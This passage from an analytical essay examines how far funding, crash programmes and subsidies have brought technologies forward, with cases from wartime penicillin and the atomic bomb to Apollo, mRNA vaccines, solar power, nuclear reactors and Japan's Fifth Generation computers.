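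The evidence on energy is more divided. Howell notes that one study of federal energy research found little crowding out, while another found some.

Funding for safeguards can also displace safety work within the field. If a company already has ten engineers working on a safety feature and a foundation starts paying for the same work, the company can move its engineers to the product itself. The foundation's accounts then show more spending on safety, while the hazardous technology gains ten engineers. None of these studies measures this shift, because they do not sort research into protective and hazardous.

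### When there are not enough researchers

Even when public funding displaces no other spending, it may buy less research than it seems to. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so much of any increase in government spending goes into higher pay for the same people. He found that American public research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that the usual figures for the effect of research spending could be 30–50% too high as a result. Companies without government money must also pay the higher salaries, so they can afford fewer scientists.

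The number of researchers a larger budget adds depends on how strongly they respond to pay. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on salaries, and each 1% rise in pay attracts 0.5% more researchers. A 20% increase in the budget would then raise pay by about 13% and the number of researchers by only about 6%. If each 1% rise in pay attracted 2% more researchers, the same increase would raise pay by about 6% and the number of researchers by about 13%.

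The second case is more likely in a small field, because it can draw people from larger ones nearby. A new programme on vaccine safety can hire immunologists, but a government that wants to double all medical research will find few people to hire who are not already doing it. The neighbouring field loses the people the small one gains. This could help a funder who cares about relative timing, if the recruits would otherwise have worked on the hazard. If they would have worked on another kind of protection, that loss offsets part of the gain.

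Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research in their study included more research jobs as well as higher pay. This is compatible with Goolsbee's result because the supply of researchers takes time to grow. Over several years, universities train more people and others change occupation, so extra money pays for more research. In an emergency, a funder mostly has to compete for existing researchers.

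### How long from grant to product

Azoulay and colleagues also measured how long grant-funded research takes to contribute to a patent. They recorded the share of NIH grants that had produced a paper cited in a patent.

| Grants | Years since funding | Share with a paper cited in a patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy and infectious diseases | about 15 | over 60% |
| Mental health | about 15 | 20% |
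| All institutes, awarded 1980–85 | 10 | 20% |
| All institutes, awarded 1991–95 | 10 | almost 40% |
| All institutes, counting only patents on approved drugs | 20 | under 5% |

The delay was shorter for later grants. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the NIH's efforts to make research more practical may have worked, or that scientists and companies had begun to patent at an earlier stage. If the second explanation is right, patients did not benefit any sooner.

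Medicine is slow, partly because of clinical trials, and a field such as software should move faster. The NIH also funds mostly basic research, which is further from use than a project to build a particular safeguard. Even so, most of the grants from the early 1990s had not contributed to any patent within ten years, so basic research may be too slow to meet a hazard expected within a decade.

### Do these studies measure arrival?

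Hardly any of this research measures when a technology first worked. In its *Research Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists complains that studies of public research concentrate on a few easily measured outcomes, such as patents, papers and financial returns. A patent can describe something that does not work yet, as Lilienfeld's did, or a small improvement to something that has worked for years. Counting clinical trials comes closer to measuring arrival, but most drugs that enter trials fail.

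The lags also don't measure whether a grant made a drug arrive sooner, because they don't account for when the drug would have arrived without that grant. Another grant might have led to the same drug a year later. The cut-off studies can't rule this out, because they count patents and don't track individual inventions.

Economists could get closer to an answer by using drug approval dates. They could take pairs of diseases that looked equally close to a first effective treatment, where only one had by chance received extra NIH money, and check which treatment came first. They would need a very large number of pairs, because fewer than one grant in twenty has contributed to an approved drug after twenty years.

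## What did crash programmes bring forward?

A crash programme spends heavily to reach one result by a deadline, and accepts waste that an ordinary funder would avoid. If money can bring a technology forward by years, the effect should be visible in these programmes. They also tend to have rivals, whose progress gives some idea of when the technology would have arrived without the money.

### How America organised wartime research

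Before the Second World War, the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee to fund weapons research, and in 1941 he made it part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at MIT, ran it. In *America, Jump-started* (2020), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat counted 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 companies, universities and other contractors, worth about $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

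Bush's staff at OSRD chose problems together with the military and paid outside laboratories to solve them. Sampat, in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (2022), describes how the staff funded rival approaches when nobody knew which would work, passed results between contractors, and helped with production and use in the field. They were willing to spend extra money to save time. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD is a better model for some modern problems than the Manhattan Project, which began as an OSRD section.

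Money alone could not have done this so quickly, because scientists were scarce. By the autumn of 1941 OSRD's research already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. Moving them to war research probably slowed the physics and chemistry that didn't help the war.

Some claims made for the programme are hard to check. In 1946 MIT, which hosted the main radar laboratory, wrote that five years of work had advanced knowledge in the field by 25 years. MIT was praising a laboratory it hosted, and the work also relied on the cavity magnetron, a British invention that made powerful short-wave radar possible.

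### What happened to American patents

Gross and Sampat tested whether the spending changed what Americans invented after the war. They ranked technologies by the share of American patents from 1941–48 that came from OSRD contracts. Then they compared patents in the United States with patents in Britain and France between 1930 and 1970, leaving out the war years. In simplified form, they measured

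effect = (*U*₁ − *F*₁) − (*U*₀ − *F*₀)

where *U* is the growth of American patents, *F* is the growth of foreign patents, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark technologies with and without OSRD funding. A worldwide boom in electronics would raise both *U*₁ and *F*₁ and so cancel out. A general rise in American patenting would cancel out too, because it would raise *U*₀ as well as *U*₁.

In the most heavily funded quarter of technologies, there were over 40% more American patents after the war than this comparison would predict, and the gap had passed 50% by 1970. The effects were smaller in technologies that received less OSRD money. Before the war, American and foreign patents in the funded technologies had followed similar trends, which makes it less likely that OSRD had picked fields where America was already pulling ahead.

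The spending also had lasting local effects. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back when it ended, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level. Gross and Sampat found that neither the original contractors nor later government research money explained this kind of growth. New companies had moved in or started up near the old laboratories. In their working paper, they tracked the effects to 1970, and the published version, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), reports that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

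The foreign comparison could make OSRD look more effective than it was, because Germany occupied France and bombed Britain, which may have hurt their electronics industries more than their other industries. The American military's Cold War orders for electronic equipment may also explain some of the difference. Still, the effect is large and the trends diverge at the right time, so this is good evidence that OSRD raised activity for decades in the fields it funded.

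Patent counts don't show when any technology arrived. Allied forces used microwave radar during the war, but patenting in Middlesex only took off in the 1950s, so dating radar by the rise in patents would put its arrival about ten years too late. In medicine, most of the work was never patented. OSRD's medical contracts led to nearly 2,500 scientific papers but just 81 patents, because academic scientists generally disapproved of patenting medical discoveries and OSRD kept the right to decide on most medical patents.

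### Penicillin by two routes

*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) reports that OSRD's Committee on Medical Research spent about $400 million in today's money during the war, about the cost of four hours of military operations. The committee's best-known success was penicillin.

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the substance responsible, penicillin. Gaynes (2017) reports in *The Discovery of Penicillin* that for the next ten years nobody made progress on isolating it as a drug. Then Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley at Oxford purified enough to protect infected mice and, in February 1941, to treat a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within a day, but the supply ran out and he died a few weeks later. British drug companies were too busy with war work to mass-produce penicillin, so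 Florey and Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer.

At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers got far more penicillin by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch. A strain from a mouldy market cantaloupe then produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's strain. Drug companies worked out how to grow the mould in deep tanks of stirred, aerated liquid instead of shallow dishes. They had some relevant experience. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* explains that American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and canned food. Pfizer had started doing this in 1919.

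The medical committee paid for little of this research. It persuaded companies to take part, got them to share some of their results, and spent about 8% of its budget on penicillin for trials. After the trials went well, the War Production Board, which managed wartime industry, helped about 20 producers with construction and supplies. The country's penicillin supply grew from enough for fewer than 100 patients at the end of 1942 to enough for the Allied forces by September 1943.

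The committee's leaders had thought chemists were more likely than mould growers to produce penicillin in bulk, so they put more research money into making it synthetically. Nine companies, two universities and a government laboratory worked on the problem, but they had no usable process by the end of the war. Their work later helped chemists develop improved penicillins. If the committee had funded only synthesis, the army might have had very little penicillin, which is a good argument for funding rival approaches when time matters more than money.

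Work in occupied Europe gives some idea of what would have happened without the American effort. In 1943 a yeast company in Delft, the Netherlands, started looking for penicillin with only Fleming's 1929 paper as a guide. It was growing the mould in milk bottles by July 1944 and selling the drug by January 1946. German scientists made some by October 1944, and French scientists made enough for about 30 patients before the war ended. The Delft team was not fully independent, because in the summer of 1944 it received a Swiss journal article that described the Allied methods. Even so, small amounts of penicillin would probably have been on sale within a year or two of the war's end. The American effort brought forward mass production, perhaps by a few years.

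The war had also caused some of the delay that the programme made up, since British companies might have taken on penicillin in 1941 if they had been free to. The longest delay came in the 1930s, when Fleming was sending his mould to anyone who asked. A few good biochemists with a modest grant might have gained more time then than the whole wartime effort did.

### Malaria drugs and vaccines

The medical committee spent over 20% of its budget on malaria. The Japanese invasion of Java had cut off the supply of quinine, the standard drug, so American researchers examined more than 14,000 compounds. They tested the promising ones on animals, then on patients, and then on soldiers in the field.

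The army ended up using atabrine, which German researchers had developed and American companies had sold since the early 1930s. Doctors had worried that it was too toxic, but the committee's researchers showed that it was relatively safe and worked out the right dose. By 1944, malaria among the troops had fallen sharply. According to Sampat, a historian of the programme later said that the loss of quinine would have been no concern in 1941 if doctors had known then what they knew about atabrine in 1944.

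If arrival means working well enough for the intended use, atabrine arrived for the army in about 1943, more than ten years after it went on sale. The programme achieved this by testing an existing drug. It also studied chloroquine, which German chemists had first made in 1934. Chloroquine became a revolutionary treatment for malaria soon after the war, but the American researchers turned to it too late to help the troops.

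Vaccines show more clearly how much a crash programme depends on earlier science. Before the war, scientists had isolated the influenza virus and learned to grow it. The remaining work was mostly bulk production and testing, and within two years of the committee starting work, companies could make 10 million doses for the army. Pneumococcal vaccines had a similar head start, but work on an anthrax vaccine began without one and failed to meet the army's needs. Kendall Hoyt, a historian of vaccine development whom Sampat cites, found that wartime research by the committee and other agencies contributed to new or better vaccines for 10 of the 28 diseases that vaccines could prevent by the end of the century.

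The pneumococcal vaccine later lost much of its market, partly because doctors could treat the disease with antibiotics. When funders pay for several protective technologies, the first to arrive may make the others harder to sustain, even if people would be safer with all of them.

### Which medical subjects kept growing

Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared subjects the medical committee had funded with those it had not. In subjects that were already established before the war, the number of papers rose quickly during the war but had fallen back to its 1940 level by 1970. In subjects with few papers before the war, the number was still 50–100% above its pre-war level in 1970.

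They found little sign of a similar rise after the First World War, when doctors faced military problems without a programme like this one. The results also held when they accounted for later grants from the National Institutes of Health. Both checks suggest that the committee's work made a difference beyond the general effects of war.

The committee did not choose its subjects at random, though. It took up penicillin after the Oxford team had shown that it worked, and such a promising drug would have attracted researchers anyway. Part of the 50–100% must therefore reflect good choices of subject. A small subject can also double with few extra papers. But the pattern fits the idea that money has its most lasting effect where few people are working. It also holds for drugs as well as papers, since the kinds of drug the committee had worked on produced significantly more new medicines in the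 1950s and 1960s.

### How many years did the Manhattan Project gain?

Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each brought its technology forward "likely by at least a decade or more". He considers them bad examples because both were part of arms races and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. The estimate is still worth testing because people often cite the two projects as proof that enough money can bring almost any technology forward.

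In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the programmes of the five powers that tried to build a bomb during the war. The idea was a clear case of multiple invention. Within about a week of learning that uranium atoms could split, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised that a chain reaction might be possible. Building the bomb took far more money and people, and only the Americans managed it before the war ended.

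| Country | Wartime programme | First bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Three years of neglect, then full commitment from September 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists in 1943, short of uranium | 1949 |
| Britain | Ahead on theory in 1941, later joined the American project | 1952 |
| Germany | Wrongly ruled out graphite for its reactors and relied on scarce heavy water | none |
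| Japan | About 100 researchers, short of uranium | none |

The American atomic bomb programme spent $15 million in its first three years and about $1.8 billion in the next three. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. About two-thirds of the money went on construction and only 8% on scientific work. The managers did not know which design would succeed, so they funded a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, along with several ways of separating uranium. The two bombs were ready within days of each other.

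Germany was not close behind the United States. Its scientists first tried an efficient reactor layout in February 1945, and Allied troops reached them a few weeks later, before they had achieved a chain reaction. The Soviet Union is the best guide to what would have happened without the American project. It tested a bomb in 1949, but with a lot of help. Ord reports that historians often credit spying with saving it one or two years. The Soviets also expanded their programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. Uranium captured in Germany, which they might have had even without the American project, brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about another year.

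Without spying, the Soviet bomb would have come in 1950 or 1951. Without proof that a bomb was possible, it would have come later still, though nobody can say how much. Britain's 1952 bomb also drew on what British scientists had learned in America. It therefore seems plausible that without the Manhattan Project the first bomb would have come between 1950 and 1955, five to ten years later than it did. Sandberg's estimate of a decade is at the high end of that range, but it is possible, since France and China took until 1960 and 1964 even though everyone knew by then that bombs worked.

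Even this range assumes that the rest of history would have gone much the same. Asked whether the bomb would have come later without Einstein, the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein objects that history is too chaotic for anyone to know what removing one piece would do. Without an American bomb, for instance, the war with Japan might have ended differently, and so might the arms race that followed.

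Waiting would have made the bomb cheaper. In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, Ord argues that the cost of a new technology tends to fall exponentially, taking it from impossible to inevitable. If the cost halves every *h* years, a government willing to pay *k* times as much as anyone else gets the technology *h* × log₂ *k* years sooner. In a made-up example where *h* is two years, paying 16 times as much gains eight years, but doubling the budget again gains only two more. Ord's real example of falling costs is uranium separation, which took more than half of the Manhattan Project's budget. Soon after the war, small teams built centrifuges that did it about 50 times more efficiently.

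The date of the atomic bomb depended on management as well as money. The Americans lost up to three years because a weak committee ran their programme. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report that explained how to build a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

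### Did the bomb project change the order?

OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because its leaders thought rockets would matter only in later wars. Germany made nearly the opposite choice. It began firing V-2 ballistic missiles in September 1944 and never built an atomic bomb, while the United States had the bomb in 1945 and no comparable missile in service until the 1950s. The two countries started with much the same published science, so priorities clearly influenced which weapon each got first. Germany was also less likely to build a bomb because its physicists had made technical mistakes that made one look less promising, and because many of its best scientists had fled.

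The Manhattan Project may also have put the bomb ahead of nuclear power. According to Ord, all five powers began work on reactors partly out of interest in energy, before they knew that reactors could make material for a bomb. In peacetime, engineers might have built power stations first, though the bomb might have followed soon after, since a government with a working reactor would soon have learned that it produced plutonium. The blog post *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* speculates that without the war commercial reactors would have come later but spread more widely.

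### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. At its peak in 1966, NASA spent over 4% of the federal budget. When Kennedy made his speech, engineers already had a fairly clear idea of what they needed, and work on the rocket's main engines had begun. The money mostly paid for building and testing on an enormous scale.

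The Soviet Union, the only rival, committed itself to a Moon landing in 1964, three years after the Americans, and its N1 rocket failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. No country landed people on the Moon in the fifty years after the last Apollo mission. Sandberg's "decade or more" therefore seems right for Apollo, which may have brought the landing forward by several decades.

Apollo brought its technology forward so far partly because few people wanted it enough to pay for it. Once the space race was over, Apollo had no customers, so path dependence did little to preserve the lead. NASA stopped making the rockets, the teams broke up, and later engineers had to redevelop much of the capability.

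Apollo is also the best candidate among these programmes for having changed the order in which technologies arrived. NASA's ten-year plan of 1959 scheduled the first flights leading to a permanent space station for 1965–67 and a Moon landing for some time after 1970. Kennedy's deadline reversed that order. Astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, and the first space station, the Soviet Salyut 1, followed in 1971. Spaceflight plans often slip, and Apollo may have brought the first station forward too, since the Soviets turned to stations partly because they had lost the race to the Moon. Even so, a Moon landing before the first space station would have been unlikely without the crash programme.

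### COVID-19 vaccines: research time and factory time

The COVID-19 vaccines seem to have taken less than a year to develop. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines that December. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow these instructions to make a harmless piece of the virus.

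Most of the research was much older. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. After outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2002–03 and MERS from 2012, scientists studied the "spike" protein these viruses use to enter cells. A team from the National Institutes of Health and several universities worked out how to hold the MERS spike in the shape that best trains the immune system, and published the method in 2017. Meanwhile, DARPA, the American military's research agency, began funding mRNA vaccines, and in 2013 it awarded Moderna up to $25 million.

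Thanks to this work, Moderna and government scientists could settle on a vaccine design within days of seeing the sequence. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020. Without the earlier research, the design stage might have taken years, and no amount of funding in 2020 could have produced that research in days.

Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, began in May, two months after that first dose, so it wasn't responsible for the design. It helped to pay for large trials, including Moderna's, and paid companies to produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they spend heavily on production. Running trials and building up production at the same time saves as many months as the shorter of the two takes. If trials take ten months and building up production takes a year, the wait falls from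 22 months to 12. The government loses its money on any vaccine that fails, but a few wasted factories cost far less than the pandemic did.

Pfizer took no Warp Speed money for research, but the government agreed in July 2020 to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer would surely have gone ahead anyway, so the programme probably affected the supply of its vaccine more than the date of arrival. Some of the speed came from a surge of infections in the autumn rather than from funding, because researchers could finish the trials only when enough volunteers had caught the virus.

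By 19 April 2021 every American adult was eligible for a vaccine. That date matters more to the public than the date of the first authorised dose, and early production probably brought it forward by months. The virus still arrived before the vaccine, so the order did not change, but people were unprotected for far less time than they would have been on a normal vaccine schedule.

The case for DARPA's contribution is weaker than people often suggest. Private investors put well over a billion dollars into Moderna before the pandemic, and BioNTech developed its vaccine separately. Other kinds of vaccine were close behind. Britain authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified cold virus, four weeks after Pfizer's, and China approved one made from killed coronavirus at about the same time. Without mRNA vaccines, the world would still have had COVID-19 vaccines by early 2021,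 but less effective ones. The mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% of cases in their main trials, and the Oxford vaccine about 70%. The earlier money for mRNA probably did more to improve the first vaccines than to bring them forward.

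## Which peacetime missions moved a technology forward?

Some peacetime research missions have brought a technology forward by years, and solar power is the best example. They did so even though governments usually fund such missions over decades, from budgets that rise and fall with elections and oil prices, and nobody is obliged to use the result.

### How solar power became cheap

Bell Labs made the first modern silicon solar cells in 1954. According to the think tank MacroPolo, the cells could not compete with cheap fossil fuels, and hardly anyone but NASA wanted them. *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet, 2012) reports that the space programme and the Department of Defense made up more than half of the world market in the 1960s and 1970s. Satellites had few other sources of power, so solar cells were worth buying even when their electricity cost over $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand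 times the later American wholesale price.

After the 1973 oil shock, the United States spent more than a billion dollars on solar research in about ten years. Nearly all of the twenty most important improvements in solar cells date from that decade, and most were American. Federal support then shrank under President Reagan, but the industry kept growing because some customers would pay extra for off-grid power for remote telephone relay stations, isolated houses, calculators and watches.

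In the 1990s Japan subsidised rooftop panels and announced that the subsidy would fall to zero over ten years. Nemet thinks this worked better than more generous schemes that could suddenly disappear, such as California's in the early 1980s, because a company builds a large factory only if it expects customers for years. Germany followed in the 2000s with guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Chinese companies built factories to meet this demand, and by 2021 they made more than three-quarters of the world's cells and panels. They also refined production until solar could compete with coal, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright future for clean electricity*.

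German electricity customers therefore paid for much of an industry that ended up in China. This hurt German manufacturers but helped anybody who wanted cheap panels. The subsidies also caused problems everywhere. *Power from Sunshine*, a business history of solar energy, describes companies chasing subsidies and a regular cycle of boom and bust as policies changed.

### Was it research or subsidies?

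In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall in the cost of solar panels (modules).

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Yearly output of a typical factory | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW |

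They started from an equation for the cost of a panel. In simplified form,

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × *y*)

where *y* is the share of panels that come out without faults. Factory costs, such as labour and equipment, fall as the factory grows, in proportion to *K*^−0.27, where *K* is the number of panels it makes in a year. Between 2001 and 2012 *K* rose about 41-fold, which by itself would cut factory costs per panel by 63%.

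Dividing the credit among the changes is difficult because their effects multiply. Suppose a panel costs $4 per watt, and two improvements would each halve the cost. Either one alone saves $2, but together they save $3, so the separate savings add up to more than the total. Kavlak and colleagues' method would credit each improvement with $1.50.

They attributed 59% of the fall from 1980 to 2012 to public and private research, 22% to larger scale, and 7% to learning from routine production. They also estimated that policies to expand the market, such as the German and Japanese subsidies, caused about 60% of the fall. That 60% consists of all the scale and learning effects plus half of the research effect, because they assumed that companies did half of the research and did it in response to growing markets.

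That assumption gives policy too much credit, since some of the growing markets, such as the one for calculators, did not depend on subsidies. The method measures the decline in dollars, and 89% of that decline came before 2001, so the 59% for research is weak evidence about the German and Chinese boom. After 2001, larger factories were the biggest single factor, at 36%, up from 8% before. The decline in those later years was only $3, but it turned solar from an expensive niche product into something power companies would buy.

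The results also depend heavily on the model. In an earlier model by Nemet, larger factories accounted for 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001, compared with the 8% that Kavlak and colleagues found, mainly because Nemet assumed that larger factories reduce every cost, including materials. But research clearly mattered. Nemet counts 16 advances in the best laboratory cells since 1980, and universities and government laboratories, which had no large factories to learn from, made ten of them.

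### Did solar come first, or only sooner?

Solar cells could power satellites in the 1950s but did not compete with coal until the 2010s. *The Birth of a Power Source*, a Project Syndicate commentary, argues that costs would have taken far longer to fall without German policy. A rough calculation gives some idea of how much longer. The cost of panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled, so the fall from $4.08 to $1.08 would take about six doublings. If total production grows by 40% a year, six doublings take about 12 years, close to the 11 years the fall actually took. If it grows by 15% a year, they take about 30 years.

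If subsidies made the difference between those growth rates, they brought cheap solar power forward by more than 15 years. The 15% growth rate is a guess, and costs would have fallen somewhat even with slow growth, partly because solar companies could use spare silicon from chip makers and cut it with wire saws from tyre factories. The real gain was probably smaller, but still several years.

It is harder to show that solar overtook another technology. Coal power arrived long before solar, so funders could only shorten the period in which people had coal without a cheap substitute. The best candidate is probably carbon capture at coal power stations. In 2007, when solar electricity still cost several times as much as coal power, European leaders wanted up to 12 large carbon capture demonstration plants by 2015. None of the plants opened on time, and solar became cheap first. But carbon capture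 had many problems of its own, so solar might have come first even without the subsidies.

Subsidies may also have kept silicon solar panels ahead of thin-film ones. Thin-film panels use less material and suit mass production better, yet silicon panels have dominated for decades. Buyers who wanted the cheapest panel usually chose silicon, which gave silicon companies more money and experience.

### Did the US Navy choose the world's reactors?

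Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core. Engineers also tried heavy water, liquid sodium and gas. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water won largely because the US Navy had paid for its early development. The result was what economists call lock-in, in which the industry gained so much experience with light water that other designs could not catch up, whether or not it was the best way to make electricity.

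The Navy wanted a reactor for submarines. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover pushed for pressurised water, and how the sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* proved less reliable. American companies adapted the naval technology for power stations. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at a fixed price, and they lost a lot of money on the first 14.

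Power companies then bought reactors before knowing what the plants would cost. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the time the first full-scale plants were running, the companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts, the equivalent of about 70 large reactors. This fits Cowan's account, because buyers followed the early leader without evidence that it was cheaper.

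Gillespie and colleagues also give the main reply to him. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, also funded power stations cooled by sodium, an organic liquid, heavy water and helium, and light water turned out to be the most economical and reliable. But the comparison was not quite fair, because light-water engineers had been running a naval prototype since 1953, while the other designs were often the first of their kind. A single bad demonstration plant shows that a design is immature, but not that it would still be worse after ten more attempts.

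Britain and France provide a better test, since they spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the world standard. They sold their last one in 1967, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. If early money and experience decided everything, these reactors should have done better. The British opened a gas-cooled power station in 1956, a year before the first American light-water station. So naval money did not put light water on the grid first, but it probably helped it spread later. Lock-in seems likely, but its harm is uncertain because nobody has shown that another design would have been much better.

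Lock-in can also make later research money less effective. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) reports that American funding for nuclear energy research rose by more than 400% from its low point, yet there were few successful demonstrations of new designs in over 20 years. Regulators had written their rules around light-water reactors, which made other designs harder to license. High construction costs may also explain the poor results. American reactors finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, while solar panels became cheaper as companies made more of them.

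### Can a temporary push have lasting effects?

An early lead might lock in a good technology as well as a poor one. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change allows for such leads, and he applied it to energy with Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, scientists choose whether to improve a clean technology or a dirty one, and earn more by working on whichever is already ahead.

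In a simplified version, suppose the dirty technology has a quality of 100 and the clean one 50, and whichever one scientists work on improves by 5% a year. Left alone, they all choose the dirty one, and the gap grows. If a government pays them to work on the clean one, it catches up after about 14 years. After that, they prefer it without being paid, so the subsidy can stop. If the government waits ten years to start, the dirty technology has reached 163, and catching up takes 24 years of subsidy. The delay therefore adds ten years to the subsidy, and the clean technology catches up 20 years later.

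The effect lasts only if people can easily replace the dirty technology with the clean one. If they can't, a temporary subsidy may redirect the scientists, but dirty production keeps growing. The model is therefore most useful to funders of protective technologies when those technologies can substitute for the harmful ones. Companies may stop improving a safety technology once the grants end.

Aghion and other colleagues looked for this kind of path dependence in the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They compared patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars ("clean") with patents for petrol and diesel engines ("dirty"). Companies facing 10% higher fuel prices produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with more clean patents in the past also went on to produce more of them. In a simulation with fuel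 prices 40% above their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents overtook the dirty stock after 15 years.

This is good evidence that past research shapes later research, but weaker evidence that a temporary push is enough, because the simulation kept fuel prices high throughout.

### The War on Cancer

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. The National Cancer Institute's yearly budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. Campaigners had placed newspaper advertisements in 1969 calling for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976, but the Act set no date.

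The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It then fell by about a third over the next three decades, and much of the decline came from people smoking less. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), John Bailar and Elaine Smith concluded that the country was losing the war against cancer and should put more effort into prevention.

The mission fell short mainly because nobody knew how most cancers worked. Cancer is many diseases, and researchers showed only in 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from normal cells. The institute had spent heavily on the search for viruses that cause human cancer, but most cancers turned out to have other causes.

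Funding produced results much faster where doctors already had a promising drug. Scientists discovered cisplatin's effect on tumours in the 1960s. The institute supported trials of the drug, and by the end of the 1970s doctors could cure most men with advanced testicular cancer. By contrast, scientists found the abnormal chromosome behind one form of leukaemia in 1960, but imatinib, the drug that targets its effects, did not reach patients until 2001.

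The virus research also gave scientists methods for studying retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. French researchers isolated HIV in 1983, two years after doctors first described AIDS. Cancer funding probably shortened the search for the cause of AIDS considerably, though nobody had planned it for that purpose.

Progress against cancer is also hard to measure. Suppose a patient will die at 70 whatever doctors do. If doctors find the tumour at 67, the patient dies within five years of diagnosis. If a new scan finds it at 63, the patient counts as a five-year survivor but lives no longer. Death rates avoid this problem, but they depend on smoking as well as treatment.

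### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project, a ten-year effort to build a computer whose many linked processors would draw conclusions from stored facts by formal logic. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* gives the official aim as research on technology for "knowledge-based information processing". *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

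The engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project built working machines, but hardly anybody wanted them. The largest machines passed 100 million logical steps per second, the low end of the project's target of 100 million to a billion. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the result a disastrous failure and reports that the market showed little interest even when the ministry gave the software away.

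Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply in *Japan's technology policy* that the project was basic research for the benefit of the whole world, so critics should not judge it by sales. The official aim partly supports them. But the ministry also planned to commercialise the computer by 1991, and almost any result would meet an aim as broad as "knowledge-based information processing".

The project fell short partly because ordinary processors improved so quickly. Companies such as Intel sold them in huge numbers and could spend far more on each new generation, so specialized machines soon lost their speed advantage. The larger mistake was to aim for faster logic, which did little to hasten the most useful later AI systems, those that learn from large amounts of data.

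Fusion power is a less clear case, because governments never fully funded the plan. In 1980 Congress called for a demonstration plant by about 2000, but it cut the budget for most of the decade. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though the lasers drew far more than that from the grid. More money would probably have produced this result sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

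### What separates the successes from the failures?

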